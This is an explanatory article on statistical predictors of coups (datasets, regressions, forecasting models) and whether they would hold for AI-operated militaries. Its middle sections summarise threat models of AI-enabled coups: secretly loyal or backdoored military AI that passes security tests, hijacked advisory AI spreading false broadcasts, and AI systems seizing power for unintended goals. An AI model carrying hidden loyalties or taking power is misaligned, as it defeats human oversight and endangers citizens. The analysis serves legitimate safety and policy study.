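# Statistical Predictors of Coups and Whether They Apply to AI-Operated Militaries

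## What counts as a coup, and how are coups counted?

A coup d'état, or coup, is an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting head of government. Researchers have listed roughly 490 such attempts since 1950, and about half succeeded. Since around 1990, political scientists and economists have used these kinds of lists to work out which countries and governments are most at risk, and when. They look for predictors, which are measured conditions, such as low income or a coup a few years earlier, that are associated with a higher or lower chance of an attempt, whether or not they cause it.

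All of these coups depended on human soldiers, some of whom had to join in while others stood aside. In AI-operated forces, AI systems would do most of the guarding, moving and firing that a coup needs. Some predictors work through disposition, the willingness of those who control armed force to use it against the government. These might no longer apply, because they reflect officers' pay, careers and grievances. Others work through opportunity, the conditions that make seizing power feasible for anyone who tries, and these might still apply. Nobody has observed a coup involving an AI-operated military, so any claim about which predictors would still apply has to be inferred from how they work, and it can be no stronger than the finding about human armies it starts from. Those findings depend in turn on how researchers define a coup.

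### Three datasets

Many recent studies use the list of coups in Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), which compared 14 earlier datasets to define a coup. The target must be the chief executive, so the list excludes the 1959 episode in which the Argentine military forced out President Frondizi's cabinet but not Frondizi himself. The perpetrators must belong to the state apparatus, but they need not be soldiers. For example, Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, led a 1962 attempt that failed for lack of military support. Foreign powers may help but not lead, so Iran in 1953 counts and the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin in 1979 does not. The attempt must also be illegal and overt, but it need not be violent.

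Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. A junta that collapses in its second month is therefore a success, while the 1991 Soviet coup, whose leaders deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, is a failure. Powell and Thyne call the threshold "somewhat arbitrary", but they preferred it to asking whether the plotters installed the government they wanted, because that would require knowing what the plotters wanted.

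Powell and Thyne used these rules to reject 809 of the 1,259 distinct alleged coups in the 14 sources. They found no evidence that anything had happened in 171 of the rejected cases, nobody had openly moved against the leader in 167, and 153 were rebel or insurgent fighting. After adding a few cases of their own, they counted 457 attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded.

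The University of Illinois keeps a much longer list, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*. Version 2.2.2 has 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that were never acted on. It also counts efforts by people outside the government, and efforts to displace the authority of a legislature or a court as well as that of the executive. The total grows partly because the Cline Center's staff re-examine other researchers' lists. At the end of 2023 it was 1,000. According to the release notes, 66 of the 161 events added since then came from those that Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 came from a third dataset, Colpus, so the increase does not indicate a surge in coups.

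Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) introduced the Colpus dataset in *Varieties of Coups D'état* to record who the coup-makers were and what they wanted. They separate regime change coups, which aim to replace the whole ruling group and its rules, from leader reshuffling coups, in which insiders replace only the person at the top. Poverty predicts regime change coups but not leader reshuffling coups. Telling the two apart also takes a good deal of judgment. The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) sorts Powell and Thyne's cases in the same way, and reclassifies some of them as plots or as no coup at all.

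### One disputed event

On January 6, 2021, a crowd stormed the US Capitol to stop Congress from certifying Donald Trump's election defeat. Two days later, the Cline Center said only that the event might be a coup attempt, because it was unsure about two of its five criteria: whether anyone had organized the assault in advance, and whether the attackers meant to change who controlled the government or just to disrupt it. By late January, its researchers thought the evidence met both. After sworn testimony to a House committee, the Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) classified the day as both an attempted dissident coup by organized groups in the crowd and an attempted auto-coup by the president. In an auto-coup, or self-coup, a leader already in office unlawfully seizes extra power or extends their rule.

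The January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol does not count as a coup attempt under Powell and Thyne's definition, because Trump was the sitting executive and nobody at the Capitol was trying to unseat him. The Cline Center concedes that other researchers might classify attacks by outsiders as insurgency, and it leaves the choice to users.

Rich democracies have so few entries in coup datasets that one event out of a thousand can overturn a generalization about them. In *African coups in the COVID-19 era*, Chin and Kirkpatrick (2023) used the Colpus dataset and found that no country with an income per head above $6,000 suffered a coup attempt between 2020 and 2022. That finding is false if January 6 is counted as a coup attempt, as it is in the Cline Center's data.

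### The long decline and the African rise

The datasets agree on the broad trend. Powell and Thyne put the peak in the mid-1960s, with 12 successful coups in 1963 and 12 in 1966, followed by a fairly clear decline. Chin and Kirkpatrick's Colpus counts are below, with yearly averages calculated by dividing the counts by the number of years.

| Period | Attempts worldwide | Per year | Attempts in Africa | Africa's share |
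|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–1989 | 355 | 11.1 | 127 | 36% |
| 1990–2001 | 82 | 6.8 | 45 | 55% |
| 2002–2019 | 52 | 2.9 | 36 | 69% |
| 2020–2022 | 12 | 4.0 | 11 | 92% |

Worldwide, the rise since 2020 is modest, with twelve attempts in three years compared with about nine at the previous rate. Africa had eleven attempts compared with six at the previous rate, a rise that is harder to attribute to chance. The only attempt elsewhere was in Myanmar. Africa's yearly number of attempts had nearly returned to its Cold War level, but the share of African states affected was still well below its old peak. In the 1960s, almost 30 percent of them had seen an attempt in the previous two years. That share fell below 2 percent by 2018 and was 13 percent at the end of 2022. Africa has more states now than in 1960, and several of the recent attempts occurred in the same few countries.

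Seven of those eleven African attempts succeeded. Niger and Gabon in 2023, then Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in 2025, bring the successes since 2020 to eleven in nine countries. UNDP's *Beyond Coup Events* (2026) gives the same total but lists Sudan twice and Mali once, although Mali had two successful coups and Sudan had one. Secondary summaries often contain errors like this. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) cites Powell and Thyne for "112 coup attempts and 111 successful coups" in Africa since 1950, which would mean that all but one attempt succeeded. The 112 are almost certainly the failed attempts, which makes about 223 attempts, split almost evenly between failures and successes. In mid-2023, The Hindu reported 110 of each from the same data. The dataset itself is still changing; in August 2026, Powell and Thyne tentatively added a new attempt in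 Niger and warned of substantial revisions to come.

### How to read a coup regression

Most statistical findings about coup risk come from tables in which each row is a country-year, meaning one country in one year. In Powell and Thyne's codebook, a row is coded 0 if nobody attempted a coup that year, 1 if an attempt failed and 2 if it succeeded, with extra columns for a second, third and fourth attempt. Researchers usually reduce this to yes or no and add columns for the predictors, often measured a year earlier so that the coup cannot have changed them. A regression then estimates how each predictor is associated with a "yes" when the others are held constant.

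Coup attempts are rare. About 490 attempts in just over 12,000 country-years give a base rate of about 4 percent. The share of country-years with at least one attempt is slightly lower, because a few had several. The rate also varies by time and place. The Colpus figures give about 1.5 attempts per hundred country-years worldwide from 2002 to 2019, and nearly seven in Africa from 2020 to 2022. A condition that doubles the risk from 4 to 8 percent is a strong predictor by the standards of this field, but 92 percent of country-years with that condition would still have no attempt.

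Because a straight line fitted to yes-or-no data can predict probabilities below zero, researchers use a logit or a probit. The logit works on the logarithm of the odds, where p is the probability of an attempt and the x's are the predictors:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

A positive b means that risk rises with that predictor. A one-unit increase in the predictor multiplies the odds of a coup by e raised to the power b, which is called the odds ratio. A probit replaces the left-hand side with a function based on the normal curve. This seldom changes which predictors matter, but probit coefficients are on a different scale and can't be compared directly with logit coefficients. A coefficient is significant at the 5 percent level if an estimate at least that far from zero would occur less than one time in twenty when the predictor had no relation to coups.

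Chin and Kirkpatrick's counts provide a small worked example in which each observation is a country over three years rather than a country-year. At the start of 2020, 33 countries had seen an attempt in the previous 15 years and 162 had not. By the end of 2022, seven of the 33 (21 percent) had seen another attempt, and two of the 162 (1.2 percent) had seen one, Myanmar and São Tomé and Príncipe. The odds are 7 to 26 and 2 to 160, so the odds ratio is about 21.5, and the coefficient in a logit with this single predictor would be its natural logarithm, 3.07. But a former prime minister of São Tomé dismissed the alleged attempt there as a government invention. Removing that one event doubles the odds ratio to about 43, so the size of the effect depends on a few cases, although its direction does not change.

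This comparison doesn't show whether a recent coup causes the next one. The African countries that had coups in those years had a mean income per head of about $2,750, roughly half that of the African countries that did not, so poverty could have contributed to both the old coups and the new ones. Adding income to the regression helps account for this, but a regression can only adjust for conditions that somebody has measured. The risk of a coup can also affect the factors used to predict it. For example, a president who expects a coup may raise officers' pay, and the data will then show high pay alongside high risk.

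Fixed effects are a partial remedy. They give every country its own baseline, so the model compares Mali in one year only with Mali in other years, and whatever is constant about Mali drops out. Year fixed effects do the same for shocks that reach every country at once, such as the end of the Cold War. But in a standard fixed-effects logit, countries that never had an attempt leave the sample, and the effects of conditions that barely change over decades become almost impossible to assess. The model therefore helps identify when a given country is in danger rather than which countries are. *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a study by master's students at the London School of Economics, found across 150 countries and four decades that rapid political and economic shifts predicted coups more reliably than long-run levels alone.

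A stable correlation may be enough to forecast next year's coups by human armies. Applying it to AI-operated forces also requires knowing what causes the correlation, because that cause may be absent in those forces.

### What the data leave out

Powell and Thyne excluded plots and rumors because the press often misses them and governments invent them to justify repression. Their data therefore include only coups that were attempted. They omit the general who wins concessions by threatening a coup and the colonel who decides against one because too many battalions are loyal to the government. As many as half of all attempts succeed, probably because plotters choose when to act. This selection also means that a predictor of attempts is not quite a predictor of danger, since a government can be at the mercy of its army for years without a coup attempt.

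Press coverage is a smaller concern. Powell and Thyne relied heavily on Western media, and the *New York Times* accounts for 77 percent of the sources they list. The alleged coups they could not verify were somewhat more common in regions that Western reporters cover thinly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Self-coups are the other large gap. Powell and Thyne removed 52 of them from their candidate list because a leader cannot unseat himself, so studies that use their data leave them out too. This may be the most important gap for AI-operated forces, since a leader whom such forces already obey has nobody to overthrow.

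## Who could stage a coup if the forces were AI?

The distinction between disposition and opportunity comes from the British political scientist Samuel Finer, who argued in *The Man on Horseback* (1962) that, as a rule, an army intervenes in politics only when it has both the will and the chance. Finer was answering the question of why armies, which have the weapons and organization to take over, ever stay out of politics. *On Horseback for How Much Longer?* (1994) credits that question with reversing the assumption, common at the time, that soldiers naturally obey civilians.

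### Disposition and opportunity

Finer divides disposition into motive and mood. The motives include a belief that the army must guard the nation, loyalty to a class or region, the army's interests as an institution, and personal ambition. In 1930 a junior German officer on trial for spreading Nazi propaganda in the army complained that "officers become candidates for pensions". Officers can hold such motives for years before something, often a humiliation, puts them in the mood to act. The Egyptian officers who overthrew their king in 1952 blamed the royal court and the senior command for their defeat in Palestine four years earlier.

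The opportunity for a coup grows when a government depends heavily on its soldiers, as in a war or a breakdown of public order, and when the public despises the politicians. In July 1958, Iraq's prime minister, Nuri es-Said, was confident enough to order troops through Baghdad on their way to Jordan. Their officers, who had been plotting for three years, seized the capital.

An army seldom takes power when it has only the will or only the opportunity. In 1952, Iraq's chief of staff, General Mahmud, became prime minister to restore order after the police had failed, and resigned two months later. He had the opportunity but apparently did not want to keep power. The leaders of the Kapp Putsch, a 1920 uprising in Germany, had the will but no real opportunity, and they failed.

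The mood to intervene is not fully independent of the ability to do so. Finer thought the mood could come simply from realizing that nobody can stop you. This could matter a great deal for AI-operated forces, because a person who had never considered a coup might start to if it took only a command.

Economists have expressed a similar idea as a formula. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, assume that plotters compare the value of leaving things as they are with the expected value of a coup:

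expected value = pB + (1 − p)C

Here p is the chance of removing the leader, B is the payoff if the coup succeeds, and C is the payoff if it fails. C is normally negative, since failed plotters may face exile, torture or execution. Each predictor mainly affects one of these terms. A cut in military spending raises B, because the winners can reverse it. A repressive government lowers C. A recent coup raises p, because it shows would-be plotters that people can organize one.

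If S is the value of the status quo, a coup is worth attempting when p is greater than (S − C) / (B − C). Suppose, on an arbitrary scale, that S is 0, B is 10 and C is −30. Plotters then need more than a 75 percent chance of success. If the worst they fear is dismissal, and C is only −10, the threshold falls to 50 percent.

B, C and S describe what plotters want and fear, so they correspond roughly to disposition, while p corresponds to opportunity. The match is loose because the formula can account for a motive like honor only by treating it as a payoff. General Sanjurjo, for example, led a rising in Spain in 1932 that he knew would fail, because he felt honor-bound to try.

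Gassebner and colleagues observe that researchers justify most predictors by their effect on p. A good part of p depends on people, since plotters have to make contact in secret, reassure one another, and guess whether everyone else will accept a new government. A thinly populated country may be easier to seize with either human or AI-operated forces, but plotters would no longer have to recruit colonels if AI had replaced them. A predictor classed under opportunity therefore doesn't necessarily apply to AI-operated forces.

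### How far automation has gone

A coup requires someone or something to guard buildings, move through the capital and threaten to fire. Automation changes the risk of a coup by changing how many people could refuse to do those things.

| Degree of automation | What the AI does | Who could still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Aids | Suggests targets, routes or plans | Almost every soldier |
| Supervised machines | Steers and aims, while an operator orders each move or shot | Operators and all other soldiers |
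| Mixed forces | Guards, moves and fires without an operator in some units | Soldiers in the other units, commanders and technicians |
| AI-operated forces | Does most of the guarding, moving and firing | A few commanders and technicians |

The evidence from the United States in late 2026 belongs mostly in the first two rows. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that in August, soldiers at Fort Bragg tested ways for unmanned systems to help troops breach obstacles. The aim was to reduce the danger to the troops, who still did the breaching. In November, *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* (Croxton, 2026) noted that many American ground robots are more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine is buying.

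The Pentagon's plans are more ambitious. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under a single four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a memo of November 30 that Vincent obtained. The memo sets October 1, 2027 as the date for initial capability and calls for guidance to the services on career fields in robotics, so the Pentagon expects to need more human specialists. The command's mission statement also uses the word "unmanned", which includes remotely piloted drones, whose pilots can still refuse an order.

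None of this amounts to an AI-operated force, although other countries may be further along than the United States.

### Why a coup might no longer need supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, gives the most detailed argument that automation would make coups easier. It starts from the observation that even dictators rely on soldiers to apply force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Many of these people are reluctant to follow illegal orders, and the report treats this reluctance as a crucial check on power throughout history.

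Advanced AI could remove that check. Machines would first take over the soldiers' work. Somebody would then design or alter them to put one person's commands above the law and everyone else's orders, which Davidson and colleagues call singular loyalty. The person they obey could carry out a coup with no human help. In the formula, p would rise because there would be nobody to persuade, and B might rise because there would be fewer allies to reward.

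The argument is about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and can control robots that could fully replace soldiers. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote that many researchers and industry leaders thought this plausible within five or ten years. They illustrate the danger with invented scenarios.

A state might buy such machines despite the danger, and war or fear of a rival's progress could lead it to rush them into service. A head of state who is already commander-in-chief can reasonably demand that they follow presidential orders. A safer rule is also hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, two authorities may each claim that the other is breaking the law, and generals may not trust a machine to decide between them.

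Even with human soldiers, a coup can succeed with the active support of only a tenth of the army, provided that the rest do nothing. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained why to the host, Filan, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers rarely want to fight one another, so they try to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that the army is behind them. If no one contradicts the broadcast, each unit concludes that the others have accepted the new government and accepts it too, even if most units preferred the old one.

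A machine that follows fixed rules would not try to guess who is winning, so a false broadcast, one of the plotters' main tools, might have no effect on it. But its designers might give it a rule that lets the coup succeed anyway. Davidson described to Filan a force in which 10 percent of the machines are secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 percent default to inaction in a constitutional crisis. The 10 percent would take the capital unopposed. In this scenario, the default behavior of the uninvolved machines matters as much as the loyalty of the others.

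### Five possible coup-makers

The controller of an AI-operated force is the person, body or system whose commands the machines actually follow, regardless of who has legal authority. At least five kinds of controller could attempt a coup.

Officers who command machines most resemble the coup-makers in the existing data. A general with a large robot force would no longer have to win over captains and colonels, but might still face other generals with robots of their own. Officers could also use AI to win over an army that is still mostly human. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a few officers hack the AI system that most of the military relies on for strategic advice and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support, as past coup-makers did by seizing a radio station.

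A head of government might not need a plot to stage a coup. Davidson told Filan that current US law might allow the military to program robots simply to obey the commander-in-chief. A president who used such robots to close the legislature would be staging a self-coup.

Suppliers, and insiders at the companies or agencies that build the systems, could secretly build in a way to control them. Davidson and colleagues describe an executive who has AI systems do the technical work, so that no employee knows about it. Each generation of systems then builds the same secret loyalty into the next, until a compromised version passes the military's security tests and is deployed. Researchers have already built small demonstrations, known as sleeper agents, that conceal their goals until they can act on them. As of April 2025, though, Davidson and colleagues judged this kind of deception basic and easy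 to discover.

Outsiders could take over machines that somebody else built and commands. They would need to be much better at hacking than the defenders. Their task would be easier if most of the machines shared software, because a few flaws would then expose nearly all of them. Disabling some machines and seizing others could be enough.

Finally, the AI systems might act for themselves if training left them with goals that nobody intended. Davidson and colleagues mention a mixed case in which a human uses such systems to seize power without knowing about their goals, rules for a while, and then loses power to them. Estimates of how likely this is depend partly on evidence about how AI models behave.

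Of these five controllers, only officers and government insiders clearly fit Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup. A contractor's chief executive, for example, does not belong to the state apparatus, and no one compiling a coup dataset has had to decide whether an AI system does. More of the five would qualify under the Cline Center's broader rules, but its past cases all involve people who needed other people's help. Coup statistics are therefore much more informative about generals than about the other controllers.

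### Maintainers, rival suppliers and slow automation

Machines need people to charge, arm, repair and update them, and those people, such as the US Army's new robotics technicians, could refuse. In *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation*, Tucker (2026) reports that the Special Forces' training chief thinks battlefield autonomy demands more than drone pilots and mechanics. If the machines need constant adjustment, the technicians have real power over them.

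Until robots can maintain other robots, human maintainers are a stronger obstacle to keeping power than to seizing it. A coup can be over in hours, and machines that are already charged and armed may not need a technician until later, so maintainers might not have time to stop it by withholding their work. They could do more beforehand, by reporting anything odd, or afterwards, by refusing to work for the new rulers. Davidson told Filan about a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because discontent was so widespread. He thinks that sufficiently powerful AI could replace people who withhold their cooperation, but replacing maintainers would take robots that can do their work. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could fall below $1, but they acknowledge that robots that match humans at every task still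 require significant technical progress.

Davidson and colleagues recommend buying from several suppliers, which is a better defense against hidden control. If five companies each provide a fifth of the machines, a secret loyalty planted by one of them affects only a fifth of the force. But that is twice the share in Davidson's example, so the other machines would have to resist the coup, not just wait for it to end. The five companies might also design their products with the same leading AI system, and all five could then inherit the same flaw or hidden loyalty. Using several suppliers also wouldn't stop a president whose orders all the machines follow. To prevent that, the report proposes dividing command so that no one person can direct enough machines to stage a coup.

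The objection best supported by evidence from 2026 is that automation will be slow and partial. Davidson and colleagues reply that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening, so a plotter might need only a few automated units. Their location would matter too, since a hundred machines guarding the presidential palace could be more useful to a plotter than thousands on a distant border.

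This reply relies on what human armies have done. The few battalions won because other soldiers stood aside, partly to avoid killing their comrades. Soldiers may be less reluctant to fire on robots, in which case a mixed army would resist a machine-led coup more fiercely than a human one. They may also decide that fighting robots is hopeless. Partial automation could therefore raise or lower the risk of a coup, and no past case shows which. A slow transition at least gives governments time to divide command and test the machines, unless a war or an arms race cuts it short.

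### Four possible answers for each predictor

Whether a predictor of human coups would still apply depends on how it works and on who is left to make decisions. There are four possible answers:

- It falls away, because it works only through soldiers whom the machines have replaced. A lieutenant's frustration over promotion can't contribute to a coup if there are no lieutenants.
- It moves to the remaining humans. Commanders, technicians and suppliers can have grievances and ambitions too, and each of them may control far more force than a lieutenant did.
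- It persists, because it works through conditions that any coup-maker would face, such as a capital that is easy to seize.
- Nobody can tell, either because the finding about human armies is too weak or because the answer depends on how forces that don't yet exist would be built.

A predictor of coups can apply to some controllers of AI forces but not to others. The threat of execution might deter a general who commands robots just as it deters one who commands soldiers. It would do little to deter a hacker in another country, and nobody knows whether it would deter an AI system.

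## Which predictors survive being tested together?

It is only worth asking whether a predictor applies to AI-operated armies if it holds up for human ones, and many predictors don't. Researchers have proposed about a hundred causes of coups, and they test the ones they favor with different controls in each study. Gassebner and colleagues reviewed 42 of these studies and found that nine left out even the most common variable, income per head. Because researchers agree so little on which controls to use, they can try several sets and report the one that suits their theory.

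### Three million regressions

Extreme bounds analysis is a way of checking how much a result depends on the choice of controls. Gassebner and colleagues applied it to 66 predictors, using monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011 and 465 coups from Powell and Thyne's list. The monthly data help because 14 percent of coups happened in a year that had already seen one, and because a country can change from a democracy to a dictatorship partway through a year. The analysis works like this:

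1. Choose the base variables, which go into every regression. Gassebner and colleagues took the ones that at least a dozen earlier studies had used: income per head, economic growth, democracy, whether the country has had a coup before, and the time since the last one. The time enters in three forms, which makes seven variables.
2. Pick one of the other 59 predictors to test, such as strikes.
3. Run a regression with the base variables and strikes. Then run it again with every possible set of up to three of the remaining 58 predictors. For strikes alone, this takes about 32,500 regressions.
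4. Pool the estimates for strikes and measure how much of their combined distribution lies on one side of zero. The score is 0.5 if the estimates point equally in both directions and close to 1 if nearly all of them point the same way.
5. Do the same for every other predictor, including the base variables.

The original version of the test, from the 1980s, was much stricter. A predictor failed if its margin of error included zero in even one regression, and with thousands of regressions almost every predictor fails. Gassebner and colleagues instead call a predictor robust if it scores above 0.9, though they note that some economists prefer 0.95. They ran the analysis twice, first giving each world region its own baseline and then giving each country its own, for just over three million regressions in total.

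| Predictor | Goes with | Score, regional baselines | Score, country baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any previous coup | More coups | 0.997 | 0.678 |
| Government crises | More coups | 0.991 | 0.987 |
| Economic growth | Fewer coups | 0.956 | 0.930 |
| Purges | More coups | 0.935 | 0.952 |
| Repression | More coups | 0.933 | 0.922 |
| Secure property rights | Fewer coups | 0.915 | 0.952 |
| Democratic neighbors | Fewer coups | 0.901 | 0.914 |
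| Military officer as leader | Not robust | 0.863 | 0.781 |
| Number of soldiers | Not robust | 0.741 | 0.505 |
| Income per head | Not robust | 0.704 | 0.799 |
| Democracy | Not robust | 0.616 | 0.526 |
| Number of separate military organizations | Not robust | 0.506 | 0.624 |

With regional baselines, eight of the 59 additional predictors scored above 0.9, and only government crises scored above 0.95. Switching to country baselines leaves 51 predictors, because eight of the 59 never change within a country. Of those 51, 11 scored above 0.9, including civil war, riots and a small population. The score for a previous coup falls sharply with country baselines because a country can have its first coup only once, which leaves little to compare within each country. The time since the last coup still matters with country baselines when its three forms are tested together.

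Some of these effects are large relative to a base rate of 4 percent a year, which is about a third of a percentage point a month. Each government crisis is associated with an extra 0.6 points, which would nearly triple the monthly risk. A ten-point fall in annual growth adds about 0.15 points, a little under half the monthly base rate.

Gassebner and colleagues stress that they found correlations, not causes. Timing is a particular problem because they measured growth in the year before, but do not appear to have done the same for crises, purges and strikes. A coup in March could therefore have caused the purge that seems to predict it. Growth has a milder version of this problem. Aya and Tucker (2026), in *Political Fragility*, estimate that a coup reduces growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the same year and by about five points in total over the next five. Slow growth is therefore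 partly a sign of a recent coup, although the regressions by Gassebner and colleagues adjust for recent coups.

A few of the weaker predictors may also have passed by luck. In a single regression, a variable with no connection to coups would score above 0.9 about one time in five, because it can pass by predicting either more coups or fewer. Averaging over thousands of regressions makes a chance pass somewhat less likely, but the study tested 59 variables. One that passed was population growth, which is associated with fewer coups. The only earlier study to test it, in 1974, had expected and found the opposite, and Gassebner and colleagues have no explanation.

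Repressive governments face more coups, which also fits the theory poorly, because harsher consequences for failure should deter plotters. These governments may be repressive because they are already in danger.

Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it because, as Gassebner and colleagues warn, a predictor can fail and still influence coups. This can happen with income because every regression holds a country's coup history constant. If poverty led to a coup in 1965, and that coup made another more likely in 1970, the regression attributes the second coup to history and none of it to poverty. The same problem affects any predictor that works by causing crises or unrest. The low scores for democracy and military characteristics mean we shouldn't expect either to have a simple, general effect, but they don't rule out effects that depend on circumstances.

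The robust predictors may affect coup risk differently when AI operates the forces. Gassebner and colleagues think that slow growth and unrest help plotters mainly by persuading them that others will join in or accept a new government. That would matter little to a controller who needs nobody's help. But Finer pointed out that unrest also makes a government depend on its armed forces. That part of unrest's effect would persist with AI-operated forces, since machines sent to guard the presidential palace from rioters would already be in position for a coup.

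The effect of property rights probably would as well. Where the law doesn't protect property, whoever controls the state can take what they like. That would tempt a president or a contractor as much as a general, but it might not tempt an AI system. Democratic neighbors may deter coups by refusing to deal with the new rulers, which would still threaten anyone who needed trade or recognition.

### Desirability and feasibility

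Extreme bounds analysis can't show whether a predictor makes people want a coup or makes a coup easier. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo 2026) tries to separate these effects. A global game is a model in which each person decides whether to join an effort that succeeds only if enough others join, and each has slightly different information about how many are needed. Economists have long used rebellion as the standard example but have rarely fitted the model to data on real rebellions.

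The model has two stages. In the first, potential participants consider b, the benefit of a successful coup, which depends on chance and on conditions such as income and growth. If b is above zero, an attempt takes place. In the second stage, each person gets an imperfect signal of θ, the government's strength, and decides whether to take part. The coup succeeds if A, the share who join, is at least θ.

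Anyone who joins gains b if the coup succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, so joining is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 1 / (1 + b). This is the same threshold as in the formula from Gassebner and colleagues, with the value of the status quo set to zero. If everyone can see the government's strength almost perfectly, the model becomes very simple. Everybody joins and the coup succeeds when

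θ ≤ b / (1 + b)

and otherwise nobody joins and it fails. When b is 1, a coup can defeat any government with a strength of up to 0.5. When b is 3, the limit is 0.75, because a bigger prize makes people willing to join at worse odds.

Baker and colleagues used the Cline Center's data on about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. Missing data on other variables reduced the sample to 5,076 country-years, of which 398 (nearly 8 percent) had a coup. That is about twice the rate in Powell and Thyne's data, which use a narrower definition of a coup.

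In the preferred version of the model, the desirability of a coup falls with growth (coefficient −1.43), the logarithm of income (−0.18), democracy (−0.011 per point on a 21-point scale) and the age of the regime (−0.006 per year since the last change of regime). Starting from a risk of 8 percent a year, doubling a country's income would lower the risk to about 6 percent, and a ten-percentage-point fall in growth would raise it to about 10 percent.

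Income therefore matters here, though it failed the extreme bounds test. One likely reason is that Baker and colleagues leave out past coups, which Gassebner and colleagues included in every regression. Regime age only partly makes up for this omission. Baker and colleagues also say their data don't allow a separate baseline for every country, and the income coefficient shrinks by about a third when they add regional baselines.

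They then used the model to simulate how history might have gone under other conditions:

| Change of one standard deviation | Attempts | Failed coups | Successful coups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (observed) | 398 | 225 | 173 |
| More democracy | 370 (−7%) | 207 (−8%) | 163 (−6%) |
| More coup-proofing | 398 (0%) | 198 (−12%) | 200 (+16%) |

The last row seems to contradict the purpose of coup-proofing, which is to protect governments. It follows from coup-proofing's coefficient of −0.11 in the equation for the government's strength. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments adopt coup-proofing when they are already weak. If so, the simulation doesn't show what would happen if a government adopted more of it.

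The structure of the model keeps the number of attempts constant, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. An attempt happens whenever b is above zero, and nothing that affects the government's strength can alter b, so all 200 simulation runs produced exactly 398 attempts. This isn't evidence that plotters ignore their chances, since the model assumes that they do. The high success rate of real coups suggests that plotters weigh their chances.

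In one check, Baker and colleagues estimated the direct effect of coup-proofing on coup attempts. The coefficient was −0.0125 with a standard error of 0.0434, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But given the margin of error, a one-standard-deviation rise in coup-proofing could go with anything from roughly a tenth fewer attempts to a tenth more. Even a precise estimate of zero would be hard to interpret if threatened governments are more likely to adopt coup-proofing, because its deterrent effect could cancel out their higher risk.

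The coding of failed coups causes another difficulty. The model requires data on how many people took part, which no dataset records. Baker and colleagues assume that more than 90 percent of potential participants joined the coups labeled popular and that fewer than 10 percent joined those labeled conspiracies. In the full data, all 198 of these "weak" coups failed, as one would expect if they are the Cline Center's conspiracies, plots that nobody carried out.

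These plots make up 98 of the 398 coups behind the main estimates. Without them, the success rate would be 58 percent rather than 43 percent. Counting them as attempts also hides one of the main ways a strong government could prevent attempts, which is to arrest the plotters first. And it leaves the model with very little information about failures of coordination, such as small coups that win (the main sample has none) or large ones that lose (it has three). When Baker and colleagues simulate better information for potential participants, these failures fall by about half, but that is a drop from only three coups to between one and two.

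Whether feasibility affects the number of attempts matters because the main worry about AI-operated forces is that they would make coups easier. About half of coup attempts already succeed, so if these forces changed only the outcome of attempts that would have happened anyway, the number of successful coups could at most double. If they also encouraged people who would never have tried with human soldiers, as Finer's account of the mood to intervene implies, there would be no such limit. The model can't show whether making coups easier would lead to more attempts.

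### Forecasting coups

Forecasters instead judge a model by how well it predicts data that weren't used to build it. An early example is *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014), produced for a task force funded by the CIA. It forecasts every kind of irregular change of leader, including those forced by protests and rebellions, and only about a third of its 45 cases were classic military coups. It combines seven models on themes such as protest, financial trouble and unrest in neighboring countries, giving more weight to those that had predicted well. Each model estimates separately whether a country is at risk at all and when a change might come.

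Only eight of the 3,772 country-months in the test period had an irregular change, so a model that always predicted "no change" would have been right 99.8 percent of the time. The combined model was right 99.2 percent of the time. A more useful measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen country-month with a change than to a randomly chosen one without. Beger and colleagues' model scored 0.839, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. At the alarm threshold they set, the model detected about a quarter of the changes, and about half of its alarms came within six months of one. Their list of the countries most at risk from April to September 2014 included Thailand, where the army seized power two weeks after they delivered the list.

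In *Political Fragility*, an International Monetary Fund paper, Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2024) forecast coups specifically. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether growth was below 2 percent. They trained it on 55 predictors for 192 countries from 1970 to 2019, then tested it on 2020 to 2022, always using one year's data to predict the next year's coups. The AUC was 0.878. Of the ten countries that had coups, all but Myanmar were among the 25 the model ranked most at risk.

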